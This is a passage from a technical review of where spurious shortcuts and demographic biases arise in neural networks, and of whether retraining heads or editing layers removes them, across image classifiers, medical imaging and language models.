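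LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, give a proof that covers training from start to finish. Their core feature depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input is useful alone, while the spurious cue is a single input. They train both layers of a two-layer network, using new examples at every step.

At first, the weights for both features grow exponentially, but the cue has a large head start. The network then classifies most examples confidently, which shrinks the gradients and suppresses the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if a small enough share of examples go against the cue, accuracy on those examples approaches zero as the number of inputs grows. This happens even though the network trains for about as long as it would need to learn the core feature without the cue. The weights for the core feature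 barely grow, so a new head would probably have little of that feature to use.

The result is different if that share stays constant. In simulations with 100 inputs, the core feature could eventually overtake the cue when enough examples went against the cue. A simplified calculation for one neuron gives the core feature a growth rate of 2p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.40 when p is 0.9 and 0.09 when p is 0.99. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case.

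*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves that a network learns a strong and frequent cue faster early in training. The proof approximates the network as linear in its weights, so it applies best when the weights stay close to their starting values.

### Why a head fitted to skewed data favours the cue

Even when the features include everything a head needs, the penalty on its weights can favour the cue. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues derive the strength of this preference in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. If s_k is the original variance in direction k and u_k is the head's weight on that direction after whitening, the ordinary penalty on squared weights becomes

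Σ_k u_k² / s_k.

Suppose the background direction has a variance of 25 and the bird direction has a variance of 1. With a penalty on squared weights, using the background then incurs only a twenty-fifth of the penalty for using the bird to the same extent. Even without the penalty, the head still favors the background when the classes are separable, because gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin head, which separates the classes with the smallest weights.

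Whitening gives all feature directions the same variance, so large variance no longer gives a direction an advantage when the head is fitted. But if the core feature is noisy, the cue still provides useful information about the label, and the head uses it. Holstege and colleagues calculate the head's weights for artificial data with one core feature, one cue and more noise features than examples. If the cue agrees with the label 90% of the time and the core feature and cue both have a noise variance of 0.01, the core feature gets a weight of 0.97 and the cue 0.02, after allowing for the cue's scale. If the noise variance is 1, the weights are 0.40 and 0.24.

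On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a class-balanced head by 13.5 points compared with the original features, and by 23.6 points compared with scaling each feature separately. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the negation words may not correspond to directions with high variance. When the head was fitted to group-balanced data, as in DFR, whitening helped significantly only on Waterbirds.

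These results are another reason why a biased head isn't evidence that the bias began there. The earlier layers determine how much each feature varies, and a standard way of fitting the head favours the features that vary most.

### Four explanations for a rise and then a fall

The theory suggests four explanations for accuracy that rises and then falls as an update includes more layers. In the first three, the rise occurs because a second layer can separate features that reach the head mixed together. They differ on the fall:

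- **Overfitting:** the extra weights fit accidental details of the few examples used for the update.
- **Distortion:** the head and the deeper layers change together and stop matching on inputs unlike those examples.
- **Optimisation error:** the update misses its target because the loss is no longer convex, as may happen with FMD's influence estimates.
- **Stored bias:** the bias is in the second-to-last layer, so the update has to reach that layer to remove it.

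Bias stored in the second-to-last layer would explain only why accuracy rises as the update extends to that layer. A three-layer update changes that layer too, so accuracy should then level off unless something else goes wrong. The fall therefore still needs one of the other explanations, even if the peak shows where the bias is stored.

The table gives an observation that would help separate each pair. "Drop" means the loss of accuracy between two layers and three.

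| Explanations | What to observe | If the first is right | If the second is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting or distortion | Accuracy on new examples of kinds included in the update and kinds left out | Drops for both | Drops mainly for kinds left out |
| Overfitting or optimisation error | Loss on the update's own examples | Stays low with three layers | Is higher with three layers than with two |
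| Overfitting or stored bias | Accuracy after updating each of two equally large layers alone | Is similar for both | Is clearly higher for one |
| Distortion or optimisation error | Accuracy when gradient descent replaces the Newton steps | Still drops | No longer drops |
| Distortion or stored bias | Accuracy when the head is fitted to balanced data before deeper layers change | Drops much less | Peaks at the same depth |
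| Optimisation error or stored bias | Best depth in networks whose bias enters at a known layer | Stays the same | Moves with that layer |

The third comparison suits the network that Chen and colleagues used, because two of its layers are the same size. A difference in results between those layers would be evidence against the number of weights as the explanation, but it could also mean that one layer is better placed to compensate for a bias that began elsewhere. The last comparison avoids this problem, and researchers could build the networks for it with Tsoy and Konstantinov's method.

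Distortion could explain why FMD's three-layer update did much worse than its one-layer update only at the two higher bias ratios. In the theorem by Kumar and colleagues, the guaranteed error tends to grow with the distance between the starting head and the right one, and a stronger bias should increase that distance. But the hidden layers changed by the three-layer update take only 100 inputs each, so even a few hundred images could cover nearly all the input directions. The theory also assumes ordinary gradient descent, whereas FMD multiplies its gradients by H⁻¹, which can change the weights in directions that the update's examples don't cover.

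The second comparison would be the easiest to make, because it needs no new training method. Chen and colleagues would only have to report the loss on their external examples after each update. If the loss were higher with three layers than with two, the Newton steps would be the likely cause. If it stayed low while test accuracy fell, overfitting or distortion would be more likely.

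## Tests on data about people and on medical images

Overfitting may be one reason why updating more layers can do harm. It is a particular problem when the goal is equal treatment, because a large network can satisfy a fairness criterion on its training data simply by getting almost every training example right.

### Fairness that does not carry over to new people

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues found this problem in CheXpert, a public collection of more than 220,000 chest X-rays. They trained a 121-layer network to detect five conditions and added terms to the loss that penalized treating men and women differently. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. The table gives the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged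 over the five conditions.

| Penalty | Training images | About 44,700 held-out images | 234 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Unequal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Even without a penalty, the gap on the training images was only 0.002, so the penalties had almost nothing to correct. On the test images, two of the three penalties gave a larger gap than no penalty. Applying the penalties to the held-out images didn't help either, and the test gaps were between 0.054 and 0.091.

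With only 234 test images, though, chance alone can easily make the AUCs for men and women differ by several hundredths. On the much larger held-out set, the first three penalties made almost no difference. So the penalties did not help, but there is only weak evidence that they made the network less fair.

Cherepanova and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 for face recognition to separate the faces of different women more widely. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of people in the training set, but rose from 4.2 points to 8.1 on photographs of people the network had never seen.

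Reducing unfairness between two groups can also increase it between others. For one lung condition, again on the small test set, the unequal-loss penalty reduced the gap between men and women from 0.088 to 0.016 but increased the differences between age groups.

### A new head with a fairness penalty

A head has far fewer weights than a whole network, so it should overfit less. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, therefore trained a ResNet-18 in the standard way, froze its feature extractor and fitted a new head to group-balanced data. This is Deep Feature Reweighting with a fairness penalty added. For equalised odds, the new head minimises

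L + α(fpr + fnr),

where L is a weighted classification loss, α sets the strength of the penalty, and

fpr = | Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − yᵢ)aᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − yᵢ)(1 − aᵢ) / Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ) |,

fnr = | Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)yᵢaᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ − Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ(1 − aᵢ) / Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ) |.

For hair colour, yᵢ is 1 for a blond person, aᵢ is 1 for a man, and pᵢ is the predicted probability of "blond". The penalty uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions so that gradient descent can reduce it.

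As printed, this penalty matches equalised odds only if the data are balanced. Each fraction's denominator is the total number of people of one sex, so fnr compares missed blond men as a share of *all* men with missed blond women as a share of *all* women. In the CelebA training set, 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond. The fnr term would therefore be zero for a classifier whose miss rate for blond men was 12 times its miss rate for blond women. In group-balanced data, half of each sex is blond, and the term is zero only when the two miss rates are equal.

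Mao and colleagues tested the method on predicting hair colour in CelebA and on predicting whether someone is over 35 in UTKFace, with gender as the protected attribute in UTKFace. The gap in the table is the larger of the two differences that must be zero under equalised odds. All figures are averages over 20 runs.

| Method | CelebA accuracy | CelebA gap, training | CelebA gap, test | UTKFace accuracy | UTKFace gap, test |
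|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, penalty | 91.4% | 0.000 | 0.499 | 80.4% | 0.141 |
| New head, unbalanced data | 91.3% | 0.308 | 0.327 | 79.3% | 0.152 |
| New head, balanced data | 90.8% | 0.100 | 0.207 | 79.7% | 0.104 |
| New head, unbalanced data, penalty | 90.1% | 0.177 | 0.153 | 79.3% | 0.140 |
| New head, balanced data, penalty | 89.2% | 0.031 | 0.107 | 78.1% | 0.026 |

The first row shows the overfitting that Cherepanova and colleagues described. The whole network satisfied equalised odds perfectly on its training data but had a gap of 0.499 on the test data. Training a new head on balanced data with the penalty cut the gap to 0.107 and lowered accuracy by about two points. The penalty also improves on balancing alone, most clearly on UTKFace.

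Some overfitting remains, since the gap for the last method is still more than three times as large on the CelebA test data as on the training data. One likely reason is that the balanced set reuses images that trained the feature extractor, including 1,387 of its 1,569 images of blond men. Nguyen and colleagues found that new heads do much better on unseen examples, so keeping the two sets of images separate might reduce the gap further.

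### Updating other blocks on the same data

The comparison with the whole network changes both the data and the layers being updated. In an appendix, Mao and colleagues held the balanced data and the fairness objectives fixed and updated one part of the network at a time. The last column comes from separate runs that minimised the loss on the worst group.

| Part updated | Accuracy | Equalised-odds gap | Worst-group accuracy |
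|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 91.6% | 0.182 | 42.3% |
| First block | 90.3% | 0.071 | 86.0% |
| Second block | 89.6% | 0.081 | 83.3% |
| Third block | 88.3% | 0.084 | 81.2% |
| Fourth block | 88.3% | 0.135 | 77.0% |
| Last layer | 86.3% | 0.109 | 78.1% |

Updating the first block worked better than updating the last layer on all three measures. Lee and colleagues found the opposite for the same task in their work on surgical fine-tuning. As with *AIM-Fair*, the amount of data may explain the difference, since Lee and colleagues had only 100 images from each group, compared with 1,569 here.

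The ranking is still uncertain. The test set has 180 blond men, so the last layer's eight-point disadvantage in worst-group accuracy amounts to about 14 people. The last-layer method's accuracy is also 86.3% here but 89.2% in the main results, which suggests that some settings differed. But the appendix does not support the idea that the last layer is the best place to make a network fairer when balanced data are plentiful.

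Mao and colleagues also fitted heads to a feature extractor trained only on ImageNet. When they used unbalanced CelebA data, the gap was 0.412, larger than the 0.327 for features trained on CelebA. ImageNet training doesn't use CelebA's hair labels, so these features can't have learned the dataset's link between blond hair and gender. Fitting the head to unbalanced data was therefore enough to produce a large gap.

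Tsoy and Konstantinov, by contrast, found that a skewed head on clean features caused little extra error. Their clean features came from training on CelebA itself and probably represented hair colour better, making gender less useful for the head's predictions. This fits Ye and colleagues' theory that a head relies more on the cue when the core feature is noisy. With balanced data and the penalty, the ImageNet features gave a gap of only 0.062, though accuracy was 84.1%.

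### Does the last layer hold too little information?

Sulaiman and Roy (2023), in *THE FAIRNESS STITCH*, argue against debiasing the last layer. In their account, the later layers gradually discard information about the input during training, so the mutual information I(X; T) between the image X and a late layer's output T becomes very small. They conclude that the last layer contains little information about the bias and that fairness constraints should act on earlier layers.

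The conclusion doesn't follow. An image can contain many thousands of bits of information, while each gender label in CelebA contains slightly less than one bit, so a layer could discard nearly everything about the photograph and still encode gender perfectly.

If I(X; T) were close to zero in absolute terms, the layer would indeed have almost no information about gender. But it would also be useless for the task. A layer learns about the label Y only through the image, so

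I(Y; T) ≤ I(X; T).

Sulaiman and Roy say the ideal value of I(Y; T) in the last layers is 0.8 to 1 bit. At that value, those layers must contain at least 0.8 bits of information about the image, which could include a lot of information about gender.

Measurements also count against the argument. Cherepanova and colleagues predicted gender with 97% accuracy from the final features of a face-recognition network. Nahon and colleagues' probe for gender was also well above chance on a network that classifies hair colour, a task that may require less information about gender than recognising people does.

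Sulaiman and Roy's own method doesn't change the earlier layers either. It freezes the whole trained network and inserts a new linear layer, the "stitch", just before the head. The stitch then trains on balanced data with a fairness penalty. If z holds the penultimate features, S is the stitch's weight matrix and w holds the weights of the frozen head, the score is

w · (Sz) = (Sᵀw) · z,

ignoring constants. This is still a weighted sum of the frozen features, so for two classes the stitch can't produce any classifier that a new head couldn't. In the two-feature network, a stitch that doubles the bird feature and divides the background feature by four turns weights of 1 and 2 into 2 and 0.5, the same repair as before.

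| Method | CelebA accuracy | CelebA gap | UTKFace accuracy | UTKFace gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New head, as in Mao and colleagues | 87.6% | 0.110 | 79.6% | 0.062 |
| Stitch before a frozen head | 87.4% | 0.081 | 79.3% | 0.058 |

The stitch has slightly smaller equalised-odds gaps, but the results include no standard deviations. If the CelebA difference comes from blond men, it amounts to about five people. Both methods can represent the same classifiers, so any real advantage must come from how gradient descent reaches the solution.

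Removing gender from the features wouldn't guarantee equal treatment. Cherepanova and colleagues trained a network to hide gender from a second network that tried to predict it. When they did this by altering the features of women, accuracy for women fell and the gap between men and women in face recognition grew from 4.6 points to 8.4. They also point out that if the features contain no information about gender, every classifier built on them satisfies demographic parity. On CelebA, such a classifier can't also satisfy equalised odds unless its predictions are unrelated to hair colour.

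### Coloured patches in skin images

Shortcuts in medical images are often less clear-cut than a bird's background. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images in their data show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant images do. They pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group for retraining and testing.

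| Test images | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, originally the worst group, rose by 21 points. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by 17 points, so the new head gives many more false alarms.

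As on CelebA, balancing the classes could produce both changes even if the head still uses patches. Malignant lesions make up 12% of the training images but half of the balanced set.

These figures don't clearly show that the pasted patches misled the original head. If the patches had made the network more likely to classify lesions as benign, it should have missed a larger share of malignant lesions with a patch than without one, but it missed about 35% of both. Perhaps the network didn't respond to pasted patches as it did to real ones.

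It is also strange that, in both classes, the new head is more accurate on images with a patch, because a head that treated every patch as a sign of harmless skin would do worse on malignant lesions with one. This may be because the new head learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. Every malignant image with a patch had a pasted one, so balancing the groups may have introduced a new shortcut.

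Le and colleagues used class activation maps, which show how much each region of an image contributes to the score, to look for remaining shortcuts. The maps for the new head highlighted the lesion more, but some still highlighted the patch. The new head gave zero weight to 96% of the penultimate features, including ones that responded only to patches. Some of the features it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one.

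A linear head can't separate the lesion from the patch within one of these mixed features, but it could still use other features to cancel the patch's effect. The activation maps also show only selected examples, and Le and colleagues caution that such maps may be inaccurate. Removing the patch from each image and measuring the change in the prediction would be a more direct test.

### Fine-tuning and pruning a chest X-ray network

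If the features mix the disease with a shortcut, changing the whole network might work better. In *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*, Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022) tried two ways of doing this on MIMIC-CXR, another large collection of X-rays. They measured how much the share of ill patients the network detects differs between groups, which is one of the two differences that equalised odds covers.

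Their first method fine-tunes the whole network to reduce a smooth version of this difference. The loss contains no term for accuracy, so Marcinkevičs and colleagues keep the version of the network with the least bias among those above a minimum accuracy. The second method calculates how strongly each unit influences the bias and removes the most influential units in steps.

The original ResNet-18's detection rates for an enlarged area between the lungs differed by 5 percentage points between women and men with the condition. Fine-tuning reduced the average gap to zero, and pruning reduced it to 1 point. For pneumonia, both methods reduced the gap between white and Hispanic or Latino patients from 14 points to 11. The results for a second network, VGG-16, were similar, and its pneumonia gap fell only to 8 or 9 points.

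A method that adjusts the predictions separately for each ethnic group reduced the pneumonia gap to about 1 point, but lowered balanced accuracy from 73% to 70%. It requires each patient's ethnicity when making a prediction, whereas the other methods require it only during debiasing. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest that ethnicity may be hard to detect from an X-ray, and that about 1,000 validation images may have been too few. They didn't test a new head, so the experiment can't show whether a smaller update would have done better, but it does show that debiasing can fail even when a method can change every layer.

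### Shortcuts at different depths

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is often treated with a chest drain, so a network can learn a shortcut and detect the drain instead of the disease. In one training set used in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), every patient with the condition has a drain. Other possible shortcuts described in that work are the patient's position and external hardware. Different scanners can also leave subtler traces, such as noise across the whole image.

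In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) tested whether these kinds of cues appear at different depths. They added either noise or a small square to CheXpert images showing a collapsed lung, trained a ResNet-18 on each version, and fitted a probe for the disease to every layer. They then measured how far the probes' predicted probabilities were from 0.5.

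With noise, the probes were much more confident than those in a network trained on clean images, even in the earliest layers. With squares, the difference became large only in later layers. This makes sense because an early layer can detect noise from a few neighbouring pixels, but finding a square requires combining information from a larger area.

As with other probes, this doesn't show where the network comes to rely on the cue. Noise might be easy to read from the early layers of any network, including one trained on clean images. Fitting probes to the clean network's activations on the noisy images would test this.

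Boland and colleagues also tried to prevent the shortcuts by distillation. A teacher network trained on a shortcut-free 20% of the data guided a student network trained on the rest, where the shortcut predicted the disease perfectly. The student learned to match the teacher's final output and the predictions of probes at several layers. The table shows how much the share of ill patients detected differs between images that follow the shortcut and images that go against it.

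| Guidance from the teacher | Noise | Square in a fixed place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Final output only | 0.831 | 0.662 |
| Final output and 5 earlier layers | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| Final output and 17 earlier layers | 0.272 | 0.083 |

Guiding the earlier layers helped a lot, but the comparison changes the total weight on guidance as well as its depth. Each guided layer adds a term to the loss with the same weight, so guiding five earlier layers as well as the final output gives six guidance terms instead of one. Guiding only the final output, with six times the weight, would show how much of the benefit comes from stronger guidance. The student's whole network also trains in every case, so even a fair comparison wouldn't show which layers need updating after a network has learned a shortcut.

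### Choosing weights by their effect on bias

If the right depth varies with the shortcut, one option is to choose individual weights instead of layers. *SWiFT*, the method of Yan and colleagues, calculates two scores for each weight from squared gradients: its importance to a measure of bias, I_b, and its importance to prediction, I_p. After rescaling both scores within each layer, it computes

M = |tanh(I_b / I_p)|.

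M lies between 0 and 1 and is high for weights that matter more to bias than to prediction. SWiFT first fine-tunes the feature extractor with the head frozen, multiplying each weight's gradient by M. It then zeroes the head weights whose M is above average and fine-tunes the head.

For skin tone on one set of skin images, this reduced the equalised-odds gap from 0.159 to 0.096 and raised AUC from 0.586 to 0.668. Replacing M with random numbers still reduced the gap to 0.128 and raised AUC to 0.615. So about half of the reduction in bias did not depend on choosing the right weights, and the remaining 0.032 is only a little larger than the standard deviation of 0.026.

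The benefit also depends on the network. For age on CheXpert, SWiFT halved the gap of a ResNet-50, from 0.051 to 0.025, but reduced the gap of a DenseNet-121 only from 0.048 to 0.042.

### When the hospital or population changes

Yan and colleagues tested whether debiasing still works on images from new sources. They debiased networks with images from the original source and tested them on other collections. Updating only the last layer narrowed the skin-tone gap in all four comparisons, which covered two networks and two new sets of skin images. On chest X-rays from new sources, it widened the age gap in three of four comparisons. Most of the changes in the age gap were small, but they provide no evidence that last-layer debiasing works reliably on images from new sources.

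Boland and colleagues trained on CheXpert images with a square added in a fixed place and tested on ordinary images from MIMIC. AUC was 0.548 with standard training and 0.759 with guidance from the teacher, compared with 0.737 for a network trained on clean images. This is good evidence that their student had learned about the disease. But the MIMIC images just lacked the square. In practice, a new hospital's images may contain other shortcuts, or the same shortcut with a different link to the disease.

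*Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review of large pretrained networks, likewise reports that conventional fairness methods have had variable success on these networks. Marcinkevičs and colleagues propose that each hospital debias a shared network on its own patients, since the groups and fairness requirements may differ between hospitals. They didn't test this across hospitals, because their X-ray experiments all used MIMIC-CXR. Training a new head would take the least computation and the fewest local images, but the head could use only the features that the extractor had learned from the original hospital's data and any pretraining.

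## Language models, where tracing and editing can point to different layers

A hospital can fit a new head to its own patients because an image classifier makes its final decision in one small layer. A language model has no such layer, so researchers who want to reduce its biases usually change weights inside the network. To choose which layers to change, many first try to locate the bias.

### How a language model builds up its output

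A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict missing or upcoming ones. An embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers, and a stack of blocks processes these lists. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's numbers separately. In a transformer, the usual design, each part adds its result to the numbers it received. If h₀ is the embedding and b₁ to b_L are the contributions of L blocks, the final representation is

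h_L = h₀ + b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L.

The output layer turns h_L into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 medium, a 24-block model from 2019, this layer has 50,257 × 1,024 (about 51 million) weights, which it shares with the embedding layer. The output layer of a two-class ResNet-50 has about four thousand. Refitting a language model's output layer to remove one stereotype would affect every word the model predicts, so its "last layers" usually means its last blocks.

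Because the blocks add to a running total, the same bias can be corrected in several places. Suppose one number in the representation stands for gender, and an early block adds 2 to it whenever the text mentions a nurse, so that the model prefers "she". Editing the early block to add nothing removes the preference. Editing a late block to subtract 2 also removes it, provided that no block in between uses the gender number.

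### Scores for stereotypes and for language ability

Much of this research uses StereoSet, a benchmark of sentences such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys". The blank can be filled with a stereotypical word ("soft"), an anti-stereotypical one ("determined") or a meaningless one ("fish"). The stereotype score, as used in Chen and colleagues' tests on BERT and GPT-2, shows how often the model rates the stereotypical version as more likely than the anti-stereotypical one, so 50% is neutral.

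The language modelling score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful version to the meaningless one. It is needed because a model that chose at random would have a neutral stereotype score of 50%. A model can also get that stereotype score without being neutral about each sentence, if it strongly prefers the stereotype in half of them and the opposite in the rest.

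### Tracing a bias and then editing it

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, traced gender and race bias through GPT-2 medium and then edited four models to reduce it. They adapted causal tracing, a method for finding where a model carries a fact, which runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, they record the model's internal numbers.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of words such as "girls". This shrinks the gap between the log probabilities of the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions.
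3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back the original numbers for one token at one layer. If the gap widens again, those numbers contribute to the bias.

On average over 500 examples, restoring the feed-forward outputs for the gender words had the most effect in layers 0 to 5, with a peak at layer 5. For race, the effect extended to about layer 10. But at the token just before the stereotyped word, where the model is about to predict that word, the upper layers had a large effect.

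For the edits, Xu and colleagues trained small "editor" networks. An editor takes the gradient of a debiasing loss for one weight matrix and outputs a change to add to that matrix. The editors learn by minimising

KL(P_s ‖ P_a) + KL(P_a ‖ P_s) + λ KL(P_m ‖ P′_m).

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. P_s and P_a are the edited model's predictions for the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions, so the first two terms push the model to treat those versions alike. P_m and P′_m are the predictions for the meaningless version before and after the edit, and the last term limits damage to the model's other abilities.

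Xu and colleagues edited one matrix in the feed-forward part of each chosen block. They tried the first three and last three blocks, singly and in combinations, and reported the choice that reduced bias most in each model.

| Model | Blocks edited | Gender stereotype score, before | After | Language modelling score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Last three | 65.58% | 49.42% | 93.39% | 84.57% |
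| Gemma 2B | Second-to-last | 69.25% | 48.59% | 94.57% | 89.79% |
| Mistral 7B | Last three | 70.19% | 46.24% | 93.60% | 84.79% |
| Llama 3 8B | Last two | 72.25% | 49.18% | 95.81% | 82.39% |

In GPT-2 medium, tracing pointed mainly to the lower blocks, but the best edit was at the top. This is weaker evidence of a conflict than it seems, because Xu and colleagues edited only three blocks at each end of the model and so never edited layer 5, where the traced effect peaked.

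Editing more blocks did not always reduce bias further. Two blocks worked better than three in Llama 3, and one block worked better than any combination in Gemma. This resembles the peak at two layers in the Fast Model Debias experiment, but the rankings may depend on small differences in score. The test set has 253 gender examples, so each score has a standard error of about three percentage points.

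Edits to the bottom blocks lowered the language modelling score much more than edits to the top blocks did, especially in Mistral and Llama 3. Xu and colleagues suggest that the bottom blocks handle basic features of language and that later blocks can amplify any change made there. If so, editing the top blocks is safer, even for a bias that begins in a lower block.

### The cost of a neutral score

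Llama 3's language modelling score fell by 13.42 points after the edit. It ranked the meaningless sentence higher in about 18% of comparisons, up from about 4%. Xu and colleagues describe the effect on language ability as small, but that better fits their tests of general ability, where Llama 3 lost 1.9, 4.8 and 0.1 points on three question-answering benchmarks.

Removing the last term of the loss shows why the stereotype score is misleading on its own. Without that term, the edited GPT-2 medium had a nearly neutral gender score of 52.55%, but its language modelling score fell to 41%, which means it gave nonsense a higher probability than meaningful text more often than not.

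The editors also appear to compute each edit from the same test sentences used to score the edited model. They were trained on other sentences, but the results may still overstate how well an edit works on new text. Xu and colleagues ran one test with new wording, replacing the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words with synonyms. Before editing, Llama 3's gender score was 72.25% with the original words and 45.37% with the synonyms, so changing the words removed the preference without any debiasing. Editing moved Mistral's gender score on this test from 48.20% to 58.17%, away from neutral. Llama 3's three scores after editing are within 0.01 points of its scores on the original test, which looks like a copying error.

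### Whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between tracing and editing directly, using facts instead of biases. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, could already complete correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned when they restored the internal numbers around a given layer:

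tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised).

They then edited that layer to make the model give a chosen false answer, and measured

edit success = (q_after − q_before) / (1 − q_before),

where q is the probability of the false answer. The editing method, ROME, changes one feed-forward matrix. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a strong tracing effect at some layer should be easier to change there.

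In GPT-J, the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well editing that layer worked. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME worked almost perfectly in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most informative for a task designed to resemble it, in which the edited model had to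 recover the right answer from a noisy input. Even for that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that other layers contribute, as in the nurse example, but they don't test this explanation. They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information, while editing shows where a change is effective. Their experiments cover short English prompts about facts and models of up to six billion parameters, so their findings might not hold for stereotypes or larger models.

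The results also don't support editing the last blocks as a general rule. ROME worked worst in GPT-J's last layer, whereas BiasEdit's best edits were in the last three blocks. The editing methods may explain this difference. Unlike BiasEdit, ROME bases its change on the name of the subject, such as a university, and no attention remains after the last layer to carry the change from that name to the position where the model predicts the answer.

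Finding the right weights can still matter. In *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2024), the researchers fine-tuned copies of BERT on Wikipedia sentences edited either to follow gender stereotypes or to reverse them. They pruned both kinds of copy and selected weights that differed between the two. They then changed each selected weight θ to

θ + α(θ_ref − θ),

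where θ_ref is the same weight in the other copy. Setting α to 1 copies the other model's weight, and a negative α moves away from it.

Changing less than 0.5% of the weights shifted the bias as intended, while changing the same number of randomly chosen weights had little or no effect. The selected weights were mostly in the last layers. The random edits may have had less effect partly because they were smaller, since the two copies barely differ in most of their weights. But random edits still failed when Lutz and colleagues used much larger values of α, which is some evidence against this explanation.

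These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues because the two methods of localisation differ. Comparing two copies of a model shows what fine-tuning changed, but most stereotypes in ordinary models come from pretraining. Lutz and colleagues also tried editing a BERT model fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text. Moving its weights away from the stereotypical copy removed the bias on a word-association test, but using the anti-stereotypical copy gave mixed results.

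### Different methods find different layers

Other researchers have located biases near the end of a model, near the middle or throughout it. Some of these differences arise because the researchers measured different things.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Code Large Language Models via Model Editing*, studied models that write computer code. The models had to choose a pronoun while completing functions, such as one that finds the best nurses. Qin and colleagues applied the output layer to the running representation before and after each layer, and added up the absolute changes in the probabilities of "he" and "she". The total change was largest at the last layer in two CodeGen models and at the second-to-last layer in Stable-Code-3B. In the larger CodeGen model, the last layer had the largest change in 607 of 832 cases.

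This measure favours late layers. The output layer can decode only representations that are already in the right form, and the larger CodeGen model showed no clear pronoun preference until about its 25th layer. As with linear probes, a bias may begin in an earlier layer than the first one where it can be detected. The measure also uses absolute changes, so a layer that reduces bias counts as much as one that adds it. Qin and colleagues describe the last layers of the larger CodeGen model and Stable-Code-3B as having a "correction" role.

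Zhao, Yang and Chen (2025) instead studied label bias in *Debiasing the Fine-Grained Classification Task in LLMs with Bias-Aware PEFT*. When a model chooses an emotion for a tweet, it tends to favour common words such as "anger" over rarer ones such as "anticipation". They say they target the early layers where this bias starts to spread, but the layer they choose is usually near the middle. They give the model a text with its correct label and replace one layer's attention output with that layer's output for the same text with a wrong label. They then choose the layer where this replacement changes the final prediction most.

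For emotions in tweets, the procedure selected layer 15 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. In Mistral 7B, it selected layer 12 of 32 for all five main datasets. But when Zhao and colleagues used questions about stereotypes of age, disability, gender and social class, the same procedure selected layers 21 and 22 in Gemma 2 2B, so the depth evidently depends on the task or the kind of bias. The difference was smaller in Gemma 2 9B, with layers 22 to 28 of 42 for the main datasets and layer 25 for stereotypes.

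DAMA-LEACE, from Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, edits a range of later layers. It uses prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because" to find the gender signal Z that a stereotyped profession produces. If U is the input to a feed-forward layer and V is the desired output, it looks for the matrix P that minimises

E‖PU − V‖², subject to Cov(PU, Z) = 0.

The new output is then as close as possible to V while having no linear correlation with the stereotype. Limisiewicz and colleagues edit about a third of the layers, starting two-thirds of the way up, and recommend leaving out the top two.

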